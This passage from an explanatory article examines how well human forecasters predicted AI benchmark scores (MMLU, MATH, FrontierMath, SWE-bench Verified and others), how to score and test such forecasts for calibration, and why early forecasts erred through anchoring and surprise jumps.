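| FrontierMath | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |

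Where the table gives two starting scores, the second includes results for OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is a human expert baseline.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it happened to pool two groups with opposite errors. The median forecast before o3 was roughly 30 points too low, and the median after o3 was roughly 10 points too high.

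Some respondents also started from a score that was too low. The survey gave Cybench's record as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct record, their median forecast would have been 72% and the error half as large. Epoch AI found two other reasons for the low forecasts in the respondents' explanations. Many didn't extend existing trends, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

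Forecasters may have made the opposite mistake on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 counted the best of five attempts, but the survey's rules allowed only one. The eligible record at the end of 2024 was about 62%, so respondents who started from 71.7% thought the score was closer to its ceiling than it was. Some also expected a quick rise to about 90% because scores were on the steep part of the S-curve.

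A forecast based on a formula was wrong in much the same way. Using a trend that included the best published scores, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026, about six points above the record at the end of December. Errors in the answer key probably don't explain why scores stopped near 81%. Epoch AI cites error rates of 5% to 10%, and the models it had tested together solved 87% of the problems, though none solved that many alone.

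### How to score a forecast

The simplest check is interval coverage, the share of results that fall inside the forecaster's stated ranges. About 80% of results should fall inside 80% intervals. But a forecaster can easily game coverage by giving a range of 0% to 100% on eight questions and an absurdly narrow range on two, which would probably yield exactly 80%.

A proper scoring rule prevents this by giving forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. For forecasts stated as percentiles, a convenient rule is the quantile loss. If *q* is the forecast for percentile τ (written as a fraction) and *y* is the result, then

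loss = τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if *y* is below it.

A forecast of the 75th percentile receives a penalty of 0.75 if it is one point below the result and 0.25 if it is one point above. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by choosing the value that the result has a 75% chance of staying below.

Steinhardt's MMLU forecast had percentiles of 77%, 82% and 89%, and the result was 86.4%. The last two columns show how the forecast would have scored if he hadn't double-counted the gain from combining Minerva and Chinchilla. In those columns, all three percentiles are 4.4 points lower, which puts the median at the corrected 77.6%.

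| Percentile | Forecast | Loss | Corrected forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 77% | 0.25 × 9.4 = 2.35 | 72.6% | 0.25 × 13.8 = 3.45 |
| 50th | 82% | 0.50 × 4.4 = 2.20 | 77.6% | 0.50 × 8.8 = 4.40 |
| 75th | 89% | 0.25 × 2.6 = 0.65 | 84.6% | 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35 |
| Total | | 5.20 | | 9.20 |

A forecast of no change from 67.5% would have had a total loss of 28.35, far worse than either version. The version with the mistake scored better than the one without it. A scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average over many questions, but on a single question it can easily reward an error that happens to point in the right direction.

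Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which depends on how much probability the forecast placed close to the actual result. Forecasters score very badly if they treat that result as nearly impossible, as Hypermind's forecasters did with MMLU. Spreading probability evenly over a question's whole range scores zero. In an analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, Open Philanthropy (2023) found an average score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero.

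### How much a few results can show

Both results fell comfortably within the middle 80% of Steinhardt's distributions, which is weak evidence that he is well calibrated. If the questions were independent, this would happen 64% of the time for a well-calibrated forecaster and 25% of the time for an overconfident one whose 80% intervals contain only half of all results. Two successes are therefore only about 2.6 times as likely for the well-calibrated forecaster as for the overconfident one.

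Benchmark results aren't independent, either, since one strong model can raise several records at once. GPT-4 was behind the new records on both MMLU and MATH. If *n* results have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information about a forecaster's average error as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent results. With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6. All four AI results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament went against the superforecasters, but they could have had largely the same cause.

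Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this. In the AI Digest survey, respondents gave between 127 and 149 usable intervals per benchmark, and on average 81% of them contained the result. (The percentage for OSWorld may have been calculated before its result, first listed as 66.3%, was corrected.) That average is weak evidence of excellent calibration because it rests on just five results from a single year. If one more unusually good model had come out in December, many respondents' intervals could have missed together.

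A larger set of questions allows a better test. For each question, the evaluator finds where the result fell in the forecast distribution, as a percentile. If the forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near 100, forecasters expected too little progress.

Open Philanthropy applied this test to the Metaculus tournament, in which 69 of 111 questions had resolved. It found no overall bias, but only because forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out. The questions had deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and most came due before or soon after GPT-4's release, so the benchmark results may again reflect one unusually fast period. An earlier set of Metaculus questions, with only 34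 resolved, also showed no overall bias.

### Why the early forecasts were too low

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, and some forecasters complained. The forecaster Eli Lifland later estimated a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the 2022 result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. The limit also doesn't explain why the central forecasts were so low.

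Neither low effort nor the forecasting software can be the main reason for the MATH error. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a careful forecast of MATH in 2026, and the group's software didn't limit how wide a forecast could be. The group still put a score of 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, and Minerva reached that score four years early. Low effort may have contributed to the error in the original forecasts, because the $5,000 prize for each benchmark covered four years of forecasts and paid more for the later ones.

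The jump on MATH seems to have surprised almost everyone. When Steinhardt's group released the benchmark, someone told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for models. In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025. Still, a forecaster could have allowed for such a jump, because few models had attempted MATH by then and scores on other new benchmarks had jumped before. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

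For MMLU, the more likely explanation is anchoring, or starting from a familiar number and adjusting too little. Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% for June 2023 was only five points above the existing record, although the record had been rising by about 14 points a year. Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already have beaten the median forecast, though the forecasters may have had reasons to expect a slowdown. One participant recalled that Hypermind displayed the current scores next to the questions, which may have led less informed forecasters to stay close to those scores.

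Some forecasters also anchored on outdated scores. In the first stage of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the record Minerva had just set. Many had apparently not accounted for Minerva, and they raised their forecasts considerably in the second stage.

A recent jump can instead lead forecasters to overestimate further progress. After o3 raised the record on FrontierMath by 22 points, the median forecast rose by about 40 points. Epoch AI's reviewer made the same mistake, and had thought even a forecast of 75% for the end of 2025 was reasonable.

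These causes need different corrections. Anchoring is the easiest to fix. A forecaster can check that the starting score is current and follows the question's rules, then calculate where the trend leads before choosing a number. Real surprises are a reason to widen the upper tail of the forecast, especially on a new benchmark that few models have attempted. Neither cause justifies adding a fixed number of points to every forecast. Adding ten points would have improved the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for MMLU but worsened the 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.
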